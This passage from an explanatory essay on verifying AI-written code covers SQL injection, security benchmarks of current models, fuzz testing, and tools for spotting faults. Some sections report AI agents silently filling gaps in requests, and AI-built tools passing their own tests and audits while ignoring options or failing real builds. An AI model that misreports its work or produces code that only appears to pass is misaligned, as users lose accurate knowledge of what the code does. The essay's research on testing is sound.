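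A request in English has no such definition. "Remove duplicates" had three defensible readings for the shop's address table, and "historical exchange rates" had at least two. Better models will make fewer coding mistakes and may pick the intended reading more often, but the request will still be ambiguous.

Compilers are also more predictable than AI. If a programmer compiles the same code twice with the same compiler and settings, the two programs should behave the same way. An AI that gets the same request twice may fill in the missing details differently. Removing the randomness would make the AI's output repeatable, but the AI could then make the same wrong guess every time.

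A compiler normally rejects code that breaks the rules of the language and reports where the problem is. An AI can ask about a gap in a request, but it can also fill the gap without mentioning it, as some assistants in Twiss's test did when a column was missing.

Even a perfect compiler does not guarantee that a program does what its author needs. It would compile the revenue program correctly, and the program would still print 250. Programmers can ignore the compiled instructions because they can read the source code, which already determines what the program does. A vibe coder who ignores the code has only the request, which doesn't mention customers with two addresses. The decision about how to handle those customers appears only in the code.

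The hired programmer is a closer comparison. The owner can reasonably skip reading the code if someone competent has understood it and will take responsibility for it, but with vibe coding there may be no such person.

People who can't read the code therefore need another way to settle what the program should do. The Romanian specification was one. Vir and colleagues offer another, FlowCheck, which lets users state rules in terms of what they can see in an app and then automatically checks the code against them. It cannot check anything that depends on the app running, such as a reply from an outside service.

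A user can also ask the AI what the program does in particular cases. The shop owner might ask what happens to an order if the customer is listed twice or has no address. The answer may be wrong, but the owner could check both cases with the small test table with orders of 1, 10 and 100.

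## Security flaws and rare inputs, which an ordinary run does not reveal

A shop owner who tries a program on a few made-up orders is looking for mistakes that honest customers might trigger. Once strangers can send input to the program, some may try to make it misbehave. A security flaw, or vulnerability, lets them do this, for instance to read other people's data. A program can have such a flaw and still work in every demonstration.

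Suppose the shop's website has a search box, and an AI writes the code that looks up products in a database. Databases take instructions as text, usually in a language called SQL. One way to build an instruction is to join strings, which are pieces of text:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = '" + text + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

If a customer types "desk lamp", the database returns the product with that name. But the apostrophe in "child's chair" ends the name early, and the database reports an error because it can't read "s chair" as part of its instructions. An attacker can type text that does work as an instruction, and might then read the customers' addresses or delete the orders. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection.

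The standard remedy is a parameterized query, which keeps the instruction and the customer's text apart:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = ?", (text,))
```

The database now treats any customer input as a name to look for. Both versions find the desk lamp. Secure and insecure code often both "produce the expected output for typical inputs", according to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

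The share of ordinary searches that would expose the flaw (q in the formula for missed faults) is close to zero, so thousands of searches may succeed without revealing it. A q this small usually means that a fault seldom does harm, but it offers little protection when the fault is a security flaw, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that works.

Extra ordinary testing doesn't help much either. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt part of a program that imports archives of files. It wrote 33 checks, found that its code handled damaged archives badly and fixed the problem. The code then passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests, which check whether a program does its job. It failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded files with a library function that also executes certain instructions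 inside them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe alternative and passed all the tests.

### Early evidence about code and confidence

Soon after AI assistants appeared, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot suggested for security-related tasks. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* summarises a 2022 experiment in which Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked programmers to write short programs and let some of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

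The assistants in these studies are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models write insecure code. The finding about confidence may still hold, since it concerns people. It is consistent with Kaufman and colleagues' finding that programmers were overconfident when judging AI-written assertions. People have even less reason to doubt themselves when the code has a security flaw, because the program seems to work.

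### How often current models write insecure code

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report published a test of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 coding tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to provoke.

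Checkmarx, which sells security-testing software, initiated and funded the test. It says in its summary, *The Weather Report*, that Kabanov's organisation had full control over the choice of models and benchmarks, the analysis and the conclusions. Checkmarx presents the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code rather than of all answers, but the difference is small because most answers worked.

 

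Wu and colleagues got even lower figures with six other agents. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code that contained each one, and asked the agents to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Each vulnerability became three tasks, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but it was both working and secure in only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 25%. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was also evaluated, finishing in the middle.

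Veracode, another seller of security tools, has tracked more than 100 models on the same 80 tasks. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, the 11 newest models produced code that compiled almost every time, but only 56% of it passed the security check, compared with 55% in the first report. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%. Veracode used static analysis instead of running the code and did not test whether the code did its job, so the 56% is not comparable with the shares of code that both worked and resisted an attack.

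### How the choice of tasks affects the percentages

These figures don't measure the chance that an ordinary AI-written program is insecure, because Veracode designed every task to have at least one secure and one insecure solution. Many real requests, such as a report on the shop's revenue that only the owner runs, involve no such choice. Veracode's statement in its spring update that "nearly half of all AI-generated code" contains known vulnerabilities therefore goes well beyond its evidence.

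Veracode's average also depends on which four types of flaw it chose to test, with 20 tasks for each. The pass rates below are averages over the models in its series.

| Flaw | What it allows | Code that avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | Someone can break the protection on data | 87% |
| SQL injection | A visitor's text can act as a database instruction | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | A visitor's text can run as code in another visitor's browser | 15% |
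| Log injection | A visitor can forge entries in the program's records | 12% |

A test with only the encryption and SQL tasks would have given a pass rate of about 85%, and one with only the other two types about 14%. Even if models handled every encryption and SQL task correctly, they would average only 57% without improving on the other two types.

Veracode attributes the difference to how much of the program a model needs to see. A parameterized query is safer wherever the text comes from, so a model can learn to use one every time. To prevent log injection, the model has to know whether an untrusted user could have written the text, and it may not be able to tell from a single function. Some of the failed code might therefore be harmless in a program that had already cleaned the text.

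The other two tests drew on known failures. SusVibes, one of Kabanov's benchmarks, consists of tasks from open-source projects in which people had once left a vulnerability. Wu and colleagues went further and favoured large projects and vulnerabilities that had taken many changes to fix. Each task exists because the human code behind it had a flaw, so that code would have scored zero for security.

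The same model can therefore look fairly safe in one test and very unsafe in another. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 119 short functions and attacked the code they wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that worked but was insecure in 13% of its attempts, compared with 64% on the tasks that Wu and colleagues chose.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared Claude's and human solutions to the same 600 tasks and found vulnerabilities in 30.2% of Claude's solutions and 22.7% of the human ones. The difference was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C and not statistically significant in Java. The researchers had selected tasks on which earlier models failed, which may have tilted the comparison against Claude. The human rate is also high enough that code can't be assumed secure just because a person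 wrote it.

### Whether newer models are safer

Santos de Moura and colleagues found progress on security, though Veracode describes it as stalled. They compared 32 models from seven families, including three successive versions of each family's main model. In every family, the newest version wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. For OpenAI's main models, the share of code that worked but was insecure fell from about 31% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

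The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Santos de Moura and colleagues covered 31 types of weakness instead of four, and they too found that almost every model failed to prevent log injection. A test in which log injection counts for a quarter of the score will show less progress than one in which it counts for a small share.

Progress was also uneven. GPT-5, the version between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly better than its successor, at about 10%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working code 94% of the time, but 28% of all its attempts produced code that worked and was insecure, about the same share as its oldest predecessor in the study. In one task, the older models from three companies wrote code that searched for a user's text literally. The newest models' code treated the text as a search pattern with special symbols, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that ties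 up the computer. The more capable version added a flaw that an ordinary search would not have revealed.

The libraries a model uses also affect how secure its code is. For a task that involves checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go code was insecure, compared with 4% of the Python code. The usual Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted method, so the AI had to name one. The pandas `validate` setting offers the shop similar protection, but only if someone turns it on.

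### Asking for secure code

Asking explicitly for secure code can reduce vulnerabilities but does not eliminate them. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with four models after adding one sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 25% to 46%, and two other models gained 16 and 17 percentage points, while their code worked about as often as before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. Even then, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were insecure.

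Kabanov saw much less benefit from a general instruction to follow good security practice, which added 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks from open-source projects. The models, tasks and wording all differed, so it isn't clear which explains the gap. Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

More specific steps helped more. When Kabanov had the models first write a threat model, an account of who might attack the program and how, 43% to 49% of the answers both worked and were secure. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised this to 47% to 56%. The whole procedure used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. In several cases that Kabanov examined, a model named the right defence in its plan but left it out of the code, so a sensible plan is weak evidence that the program is secure.

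Reminders helped least with rules that only the program's owner can supply. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the agents protected against memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, in about a third of attempts. With or without the reminder, they almost never prevented a program from revealing information it should have kept private. A careful programmer checks the length of a list without being told to, but an AI can't learn from the code which customer details are private.

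The shop owner can state such a rule without knowing any SQL, for example that customers may see only their own orders. The owner can also test it by creating two customer accounts and checking whether one can open the other's order page. An ordinary demonstration with a single account would not test this rule.

### Throwing random input at a program

People are poor at thinking of strange inputs, so programmers have long let computers generate them. Barton Miller and two co-authors introduced fuzz testing in a 1990 study of Unix tools. The original fuzz tester sent a program random characters and checked whether it crashed or stopped responding. Nobody has to work out the right output, so the tester can try thousands of inputs.

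Purely random input seldom gets far into a program that expects a particular format. Newer fuzz testers therefore start with valid examples and make small random changes to them. They record which parts of the program each input reaches. If a changed input reaches new code, the tester keeps it and changes it further, so later inputs gradually reach rarely used parts of the program.

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann used both methods to compare ten Linux tools with new versions that Claude Opus 4.8 agents had written in C from the tools' manuals. C is hard to write safely because it lets a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory, which attackers can sometimes exploit. The researchers traced each failure to its cause and counted each fault once.

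| | Human versions | AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Hangs | 4 | 3 |

Both crashes in the AI versions came from existing libraries that the human versions also used. A user could cause some of the crashes in the human versions by accident. The file-transfer tool tnftp, for instance, crashed if someone separated two file-name patterns with a tab instead of a space.

The AI versions had one hang fewer in total, but hangs made up a larger share of their failures (three of five, compared with four of 19). Shafique and her co-authors write that the AI code was more likely to hang, which is true only in terms of that share. One of the AI versions' hangs came from an inefficient method in ptx, a tool that makes indexes. The program took more than ten minutes to process a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks, although the researchers had told the AI to avoid needlessly slow methods.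 Someone who tried the program on a short, ordinary text would not have noticed the problem.

Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both the Linux study and Kabanov's test, but the agents worked under very different conditions, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In the Linux study, they had detailed manuals, rules for writing secure C and experienced supervisors, and separate agents audited each program for security up to 20 times. In one audit, an agent noticed that tnftp printed a server's replies directly to the screen, where a malicious server could have used them to control the user's terminal. Few people who ask an AI for an app take these precautions.

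#### What a count of crashes and hangs leaves out

The two studies also measured different things. A website that shows one customer another customer's orders doesn't crash or hang, so a fuzz tester that looks only for crashes and hangs would miss the flaw.

Missing features can improve a program's score. The human version of tnftp crashed on certain characters outside the basic English set. The AI version does not crash because it silently discards such characters at its prompt. That makes it more reliable by the study's measure, but less useful to someone whose file names contain accents.

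Shafique and colleagues found many missing features during development, before the fuzz testing began. The AI version of less, a tool for reading long files, accepted eleven options and then ignored them. The fault remained undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted the option.

The AI-generated version of make, a tool that assembles large programs from their source code, passed all the tests its agents had written and went through more than 20 audits, but it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other real software projects with it, and fixing it took about another week. A fuzz tester would probably have missed the problem, because random input rarely resembles a working project.

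## Choosing checks that fit the stakes

A clean run is enough when the user can see whether the result is right and a mistake would do little harm. If someone asks an AI to make the bars blue in a chart that one person will look at once, there is little left to check once the program runs and the bars are blue. Twenty security audits would be excessive for that chart, but they may be worthwhile for a tool that other people use to build software.

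Even a program that will run only once can need more checking. *ShellVis* (2026) presents an editor for shell scripts, which are short programs made of operating-system commands. In one task from its user study, a script had to delete the directories of users named in a text file, and a blank line in the file was a possible trap. If the script appends each line to `/home/`, the blank line produces the path `/home/` itself, and the script may delete every user's files without printing an error.

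### A rule for when to check further

A further check is worth doing if

chance the code is wrong × chance the check catches the fault × loss avoided > cost of the check

The loss avoided is what the fault would cost if nobody noticed it, minus the cost of repairing it now.

Suppose a clean run has raised a user's confidence in a program to 82%, as in one of the earlier examples, leaving an 18% chance that it is wrong. Suppose also that a check would catch 60% of such faults. If an unnoticed fault would waste ten hours, the check is worth up to 0.18 × 0.6 × 600 minutes, or about 65 minutes. If it would waste ten minutes, the check is worth about one minute. These figures are only illustrative, but the time worth spending on a check grows in proportion to the time a fault would waste.

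Very quick checks are worth doing even if they miss most faults. A one-minute check that catches only 20% of faults is worthwhile whenever an uncaught fault would waste more than 28 minutes.

Each check a program passes makes the next one less valuable. In the ten-hour example, passing the first check lowers the chance that the program is wrong from 18% to 8%. Another check that catches 60% of the remaining faults is then worth 29 minutes, and one after that is worth 12. A new check that can catch only the faults the old one would have caught is worth nothing. A different kind of check is therefore usually a better use of time than another of the same kind.

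False alarms also take time. If a check flags 20% of correct programs, and each flag takes 15 minutes to resolve, it wastes about two and a half minutes on average. That hardly matters when ten hours are at stake, but when the loss would be only ten minutes, the false alarms waste more time than the check saves.

It is sometimes easier to limit the damage from a bug than to find the bug. A user can run a script on a copy of the files, or keep a backup. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who kept a list of things the agent must never delete.

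### Whether people can apply the rule

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the quick checks that developers use on agents' work, calling them "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". They draw on the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people with limited time and information settle for a good enough choice. Under the rule, the faults found by reading every line may not justify the effort, and a user who checked everything might save no time by using an agent.

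This is a reasonable defence of selective checking, but it does not show that people choose well what to check. At first, one of the two researchers who analysed the interviews saw the shortcuts as risky and the other saw them as a way of coping. They resolved the disagreement by looking at the developers' motives, which explain why people take shortcuts but not how much wrong code gets through.

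The rule also sets the wrong limit on checking time if the user's estimates are wrong. In the ten-hour example, someone who thinks the chance of a fault is 5% instead of 18% would spend up to 18 minutes on the check instead of 65. If they also expect to lose one hour instead of ten, they would spend less than two minutes.

#### Misjudging the chance of a fault

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) measured how well people judge this chance. They had 72 people write a Python function with GPT-4o, now an old model. All of them had taken a course on stating what software must do. Half wrote a function that suggests meeting times, and half wrote one that checks whether there are enough resources to meet a set of requests.

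A third of the participants could start prompting immediately. Before prompting, another third filled in a simple template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and examples of acceptable behaviour. The rest filled in a longer template that also covered invariants (conditions that must always hold), forbidden behaviour, unusual inputs and rules for breaking ties.

Everyone wrote at least five tests, confirmed that their code passed them and predicted how it would do on hidden tests. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each function.

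| Preparation | Hidden tests failed, on average | Predicted minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None required | 21.5 | +23 percentage points |
| Simple template | 19.7 | +6 points |
| Longer template | 11.4 | −22 points |

Only one of the 72 functions passed every hidden test, although all of them had passed their authors' own tests. People who had not written a specification were much too confident in their code. Those who had filled in the longer template wrote better code but expected it to do worse than it did. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration, though the average misjudgement was about as large, in the opposite direction. Underconfidence is still safer than overconfidence when a fault would have serious consequences.

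The hidden tests included plausible rules that the short task descriptions left out, so some of the code that failed may have followed a reasonable reading of the task. People may also judge code better when it is for their own work. The drop in failures was large when the groups were compared directly, but was no longer statistically significant in an adjusted analysis that corrected for multiple comparisons.

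The longer template probably helped because it made people decide things that the AI would otherwise have guessed. Failures on tests of invariants fell from 93% to 31%. In less than a minute, the shop owner could write a one-line invariant that covers both faults in the revenue program: the program must count every order exactly once, even if the customer has several addresses or none.

The chance of finding a fault also depends on when someone checks the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) traces the development of one program written entirely by AI. Of the coding events the researchers checked, 14.3% introduced an error, but the AI's own tests caught these errors before the code entered the project's stored version. A user who saw only the stored version would have faced a lower risk.

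#### Misjudging the loss

There is less evidence about how well people estimate losses, partly because a loss may come long after the decision to accept the code. The researchers who had to retract papers over software faults presumably had not expected their programs to do them so much harm. A quick script can also end up producing a monthly report without anyone checking it again. It may help to ask what would happen if the result were wrong and nobody noticed for a year.

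### Watching the values inside a program

A program's final output may look fine even when an intermediate table is clearly wrong. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an editor called LEAP that makes such problems easier to see. It displays the values of a program's variables beside each line and updates them after every edit, so the user doesn't have to rerun the program or add print statements.

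The 17 participants were mostly students. Eight used LEAP with live values, and nine used a version with an ordinary run button. Everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and each task came with five AI-suggested programs.

In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, breaking ties alphabetically. None of the five suggestions did this correctly. In the other, it had to calculate statistics from a table of dogs, filling in missing values with the average for dogs of the same size. Two of the five suggestions were correct.

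All six failures to judge the code correctly occurred in the group without live values. On the letter task, three people accepted a wrong program, which the researchers call over-reliance. On the dog task, three ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions. The researchers call this under-reliance, though running out of time is not quite the same as trusting the AI too little.

The experiment was too small to show whether live values prevent failures. On each task, three of the nine people without live values failed and none of the eight with them did, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.206). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine failed at least once. Comparing those five with none of the eight gives a p-value of about 0.03, but nobody had planned that comparison, so it is only suggestive.

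How people found the fault is more persuasive. The trial input for the letter task contained a tie, which was hard to see from the final answer. Five of the eight people with live values noticed that several pairs had the same count. Only one person in the other group found the fault by looking at such values. Another had chosen a program partly because a comment incorrectly said that it resolved ties alphabetically.

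Participants looked more at values and less at code in the dog task. They explained that they had treated it as a one-off analysis that had to work only on the table they could see, although the instructions didn't specify this. These checks would not have been enough if somebody later reused the analysis.

LEAP used an AI model from 2022, so the quality of its suggestions doesn't reflect current models, but live values may matter more now that fewer faults stop a program. Newer tools have extended the idea. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) tested a tool that let 28 programmers judge automatically written patches by comparing what the patches did when run, and it reports that this saved a third of debugging time. *ShellVis* combines live values with a sandbox, an isolated environment where a script can't damage the real files.

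Nobody needs a special editor to do this on a small scale. In the revenue program, one extra line after the join is enough:

```python
print(report)
```

Customer A's duplicated order is easy to see in the three rows that this prints, so a small input works best.

### Approving tests that the AI proposes

An AI can also help by asking what the user meant. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that turns ambiguities in a request into short questions.

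Suppose a programmer asks for a function that recognises two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as `aa_bb`. TiCoder has an AI write several versions of the function and several tests, then runs every test on every version. It asks the user about the test that divides the versions most evenly, which might be whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every version that accepts it. If the user says the question has no proper answer, TiCoder discards nothing.

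An even split is best because either answer then removes about half the versions. TiCoder scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by that of the larger. With ten versions, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1, while a test that nine pass and one fails scores 0.11.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. Each did three tasks, and each task had five functions, four faulty ones written by AI and a correct one from a programming benchmark. The programmers had to say whether any function they saw was correct and, if so, which one.

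| What the tool did first | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Showed all five functions | 40% |
| Asked the user to accept or reject two tests | 84% |
| Asked the user to type the right output for two tests | 64% |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. The questions also made the work feel easier without making it take longer. Part of the improvement came from having fewer functions to choose from, since correct answers left three or four of the five. But someone guessing among three would be right only a third of the time, so the shorter list can't account for all of the improvement. The tests also gave people concrete examples to think with.

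#### What happens when the user approves a wrong test

If the user gives a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct function, because they all disagree with it. The user is left with only wrong functions, and checking them more carefully against the test the user approved would not help, since they all pass it.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone accepted 0 when the tool proposed it, but when people had to supply the answer themselves, half typed 3, the first gap inside the list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. People did better on another task, where both proposed tests were wrong and everyone rejected them.

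Users should therefore be able to skip a question when they are unsure. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) recommends asking for feedback where the expected behaviour is ambiguous. It suggests that researchers compare these targeted questions with having users approve every test, to see how interruptions trade off against unnoticed wrong tests.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger evaluation in which the answers to the tool's questions came from a correct program instead of people. Within five questions, the share of tasks for which the tool's top choice was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. This is an upper limit, because a person might find some questions ambiguous and misunderstand them. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) also separates real answers from simulated ones for this reason.

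The method also depends on the versions disagreeing. If the AI misreads the request in the same way every time, no test will tell the versions apart, and the user may never be asked the question that would reveal the mistake. Mehta's repeated runs of coding agents suggest this will happen fairly often.

A user can use the idea without the tool by asking an AI for a few cases where reasonable people might expect different results. One case for the shop would be: "Customer A has two addresses and one $100 order. Should A's revenue be $100 or $200?" The owner can answer that without reading any code, then keep the answer as a test for later versions.

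### Data with a known answer

The small table with orders of 1, 10 and 100 is an example of data with a known answer. The same method works for a statistical analysis, even though nobody could calculate the result in their head, because a user can invent data that has a chosen answer built into it.

Suppose the shop owner wants to know whether free delivery makes customers spend more. Before using the real orders, the owner could test the analysis on 1,000 invented ones:

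```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
free = np.repeat([0, 1], 500)
amount = 100 + 5 * free + rng.normal(0, 20, 1000)
```

Half the orders have free delivery, which adds exactly $5. The last term adds random variation with a standard deviation of $20, so a correct analysis should estimate an effect close to $5 but not exactly $5. The standard error of the estimate is 20 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about $1.26, so about 95% of such datasets should give an estimate between $2.50 and $7.50. If the program reports $50 or −$5, it has a fault. The owner can then change the 5 to 0 and check that the estimate falls to about zero.

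Repeating the test can reveal a less obvious fault. If a join duplicates every order, the estimated effect doesn't change, but the program counts 2,000 separate orders, so it reports a margin of error of about $1.75 instead of $2.50. Over many invented datasets, its 95% interval would contain the true $5 effect only about 83% of the time. A researcher who looked at one estimate would see nothing wrong, but the analysis would too often find effects that don't exist.

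The invented data must have the awkward features of the real data, such as missing amounts and customers with two addresses. There is little direct evidence on how many faults this method catches in AI-generated code, but its logic does not depend on who wrote the program.

### Comparison with another program or calculation

When users don't know the right answer, they can compare the program's answer with one obtained another way. If an older program does the same job, they can run both on the same real inputs and investigate every difference, since either program could be at fault. Agreement is weaker evidence if the AI saw the old code, because it may have copied an old mistake.

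An independent calculation can be much simpler than the program. The shop owner can add up the order amounts in a spreadsheet without using the address table, so there is no join that could duplicate an order. In the LEAP experiment, five people did something similar in the dog task by calculating a few averages separately and comparing them with the program's table.

As with repeated runs of an agent, agreement between two programs is weaker evidence if both could make the same mistake. Suppose each program has an 18% chance of being wrong, their faults are independent, and two wrong programs give the same answer one time in ten. If their answers agree, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 18% to about 0.5%. But if the second program repeats the first one's mistake half the time, agreement lowers the chance only to 11%. Two programs written by the same AI are likely to be closer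 to the second case.

### Highlighting doubtful code

People could read much less code if an AI tool marked the lines most likely to be wrong. AI models write code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and give each token a probability, so a tool might highlight the tokens with a low probability.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that highlighting low-probability tokens did not help programmers. Thirty programmers at a technology company each corrected three faulty programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on low-probability tokens, and one had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

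| Highlighted tokens | Average time | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Low probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

People worked significantly faster when the likely edits were highlighted than when the low-probability tokens were. The differences in tests passed could have been due to chance (p = 0.145).

A low probability often means only that there were several good choices. A variable could have many sensible names, so each name gets a low probability. In the experiment, this method highlighted correct words such as `class` and `return` and missed several real errors. A model can also give a high probability to a wrong token.

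For the more useful highlights, the researchers had given the same faulty programs to other programmers beforehand and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. No such records exist for code that an AI has just written, so ordinary tools can't highlight it this way.

Even good highlights can make people stop too early. In one program, the only highlight was on an extra zero. Deleting the zero made the program pass all the tests provided, but it still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine people who saw this highlight submitted the program with that bug. People without the highlight made the mistake about as often, but those who had it submitted sooner.

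Newer research has improved the predictions but has not solved the problem. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tested how well several methods could identify which lines of GPT-4o's code needed repair. One measure was how often a method gave a randomly chosen good line more confidence than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing would score 50%. Token probabilities scored 61%, and small models trained to recognise faulty lines scored 76% to 78%. But on code from real projects, which these models had not seen in training, they scored only 63% to 66%.

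Judging whole programs is no easier. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 measures of uncertainty on four small open models. The best measure for each model and benchmark scored between 60% and 70% on the same kind of scale, and no single measure was best in every case. Larger models may differ, but for now highlights are more useful for deciding where to start reading than what to skip.

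### Proof checkers

A proof checker, which verifies a mathematical proof step by step, can establish that a program is correct. Lean, a well-known example, is also a programming language, so someone can write a program in it, state exactly what the program should do and prove that it does so. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the statement holds for every possible input, including those nobody thought to try.

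Nobody has to read the proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but somebody must read the statement, because Lean establishes only that the program satisfies it.

For the shop, the statement might be that the report's total equals the sum of the orders, for any tables of orders and addresses. This rules out counting A's order twice or losing C's. But a report that credited A's $100 to customer B would still satisfy the statement. To exclude that, the owner would have to notice that the statement doesn't cover individual customers.

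Even experts can miss such a gap. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, another language with automatic proof checking, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no items that could break the rules. The specification should also have required every shared item to appear in the result.

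Lahiri recommends looking for gaps in a specification by changing a correct result and seeing whether the specification rejects the change. For example, if a program should find the numbers that two lists share, the correct result for 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 is 2, 3. If the specification also accepts an empty list, it is too weak. A person can try a few such changes by hand before anyone writes the program.

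Someone who checks a Lean file only for error messages can miss an incomplete proof. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, which produces a warning instead of an error. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of the result, lists everything the proof assumes, including any such gap.

A proof also covers only what its statement describes. It can't show that the shop entered the right amounts, or that a web server has the right settings. For most everyday code, an exact statement would take longer to write than the program is worth. A proof makes more sense for a small part of a system whose failure would be very expensive, such as the code that decides who may see a customer's data.

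### Three procedures

For a throwaway chart, a few minutes are enough:

1. Run the program, using a copy of the data if it changes any files.
2. Compare the number of rows before and after each join or filter, and see whether the largest and smallest values are possible.
3. Stop there, unless someone will make a decision based on the chart. In that case, treat it as a research analysis.

A research analysis deserves hours, since a fault may change the conclusion:

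1. Before prompting, write down what must always hold, how to treat missing and repeated data, and roughly what result to expect.
2. Run the code on a small sample and look at the table after each step.
3. Run it on invented data with a known effect, then on data with no effect.
4. Calculate the main result by another route and explain any difference.
5. Read the steps on which the conclusion depends, or ask a colleague to do so.
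6. Keep the invented data and its expected results, and repeat the tests whenever the code changes.

For a service that other people use, the checks have to continue after release:

1. Write down what the service must do and what it must never allow, such as one customer seeing another's orders.
2. Have a person approve the expected result of each important test, and leave a question open if the answer is uncertain.
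3. Run the whole test suite on the final files, outside the agent's session.
4. Test it with two accounts and with strange or hostile input, and get a separate security review.
5. Where a failure would be intolerable, consider a formal proof, and have someone who knows the service read the statement.
6. Release it to a few users first, compare its results with those of any older system, and keep a way to switch back.
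7. Turn every fault that users find into a new test.
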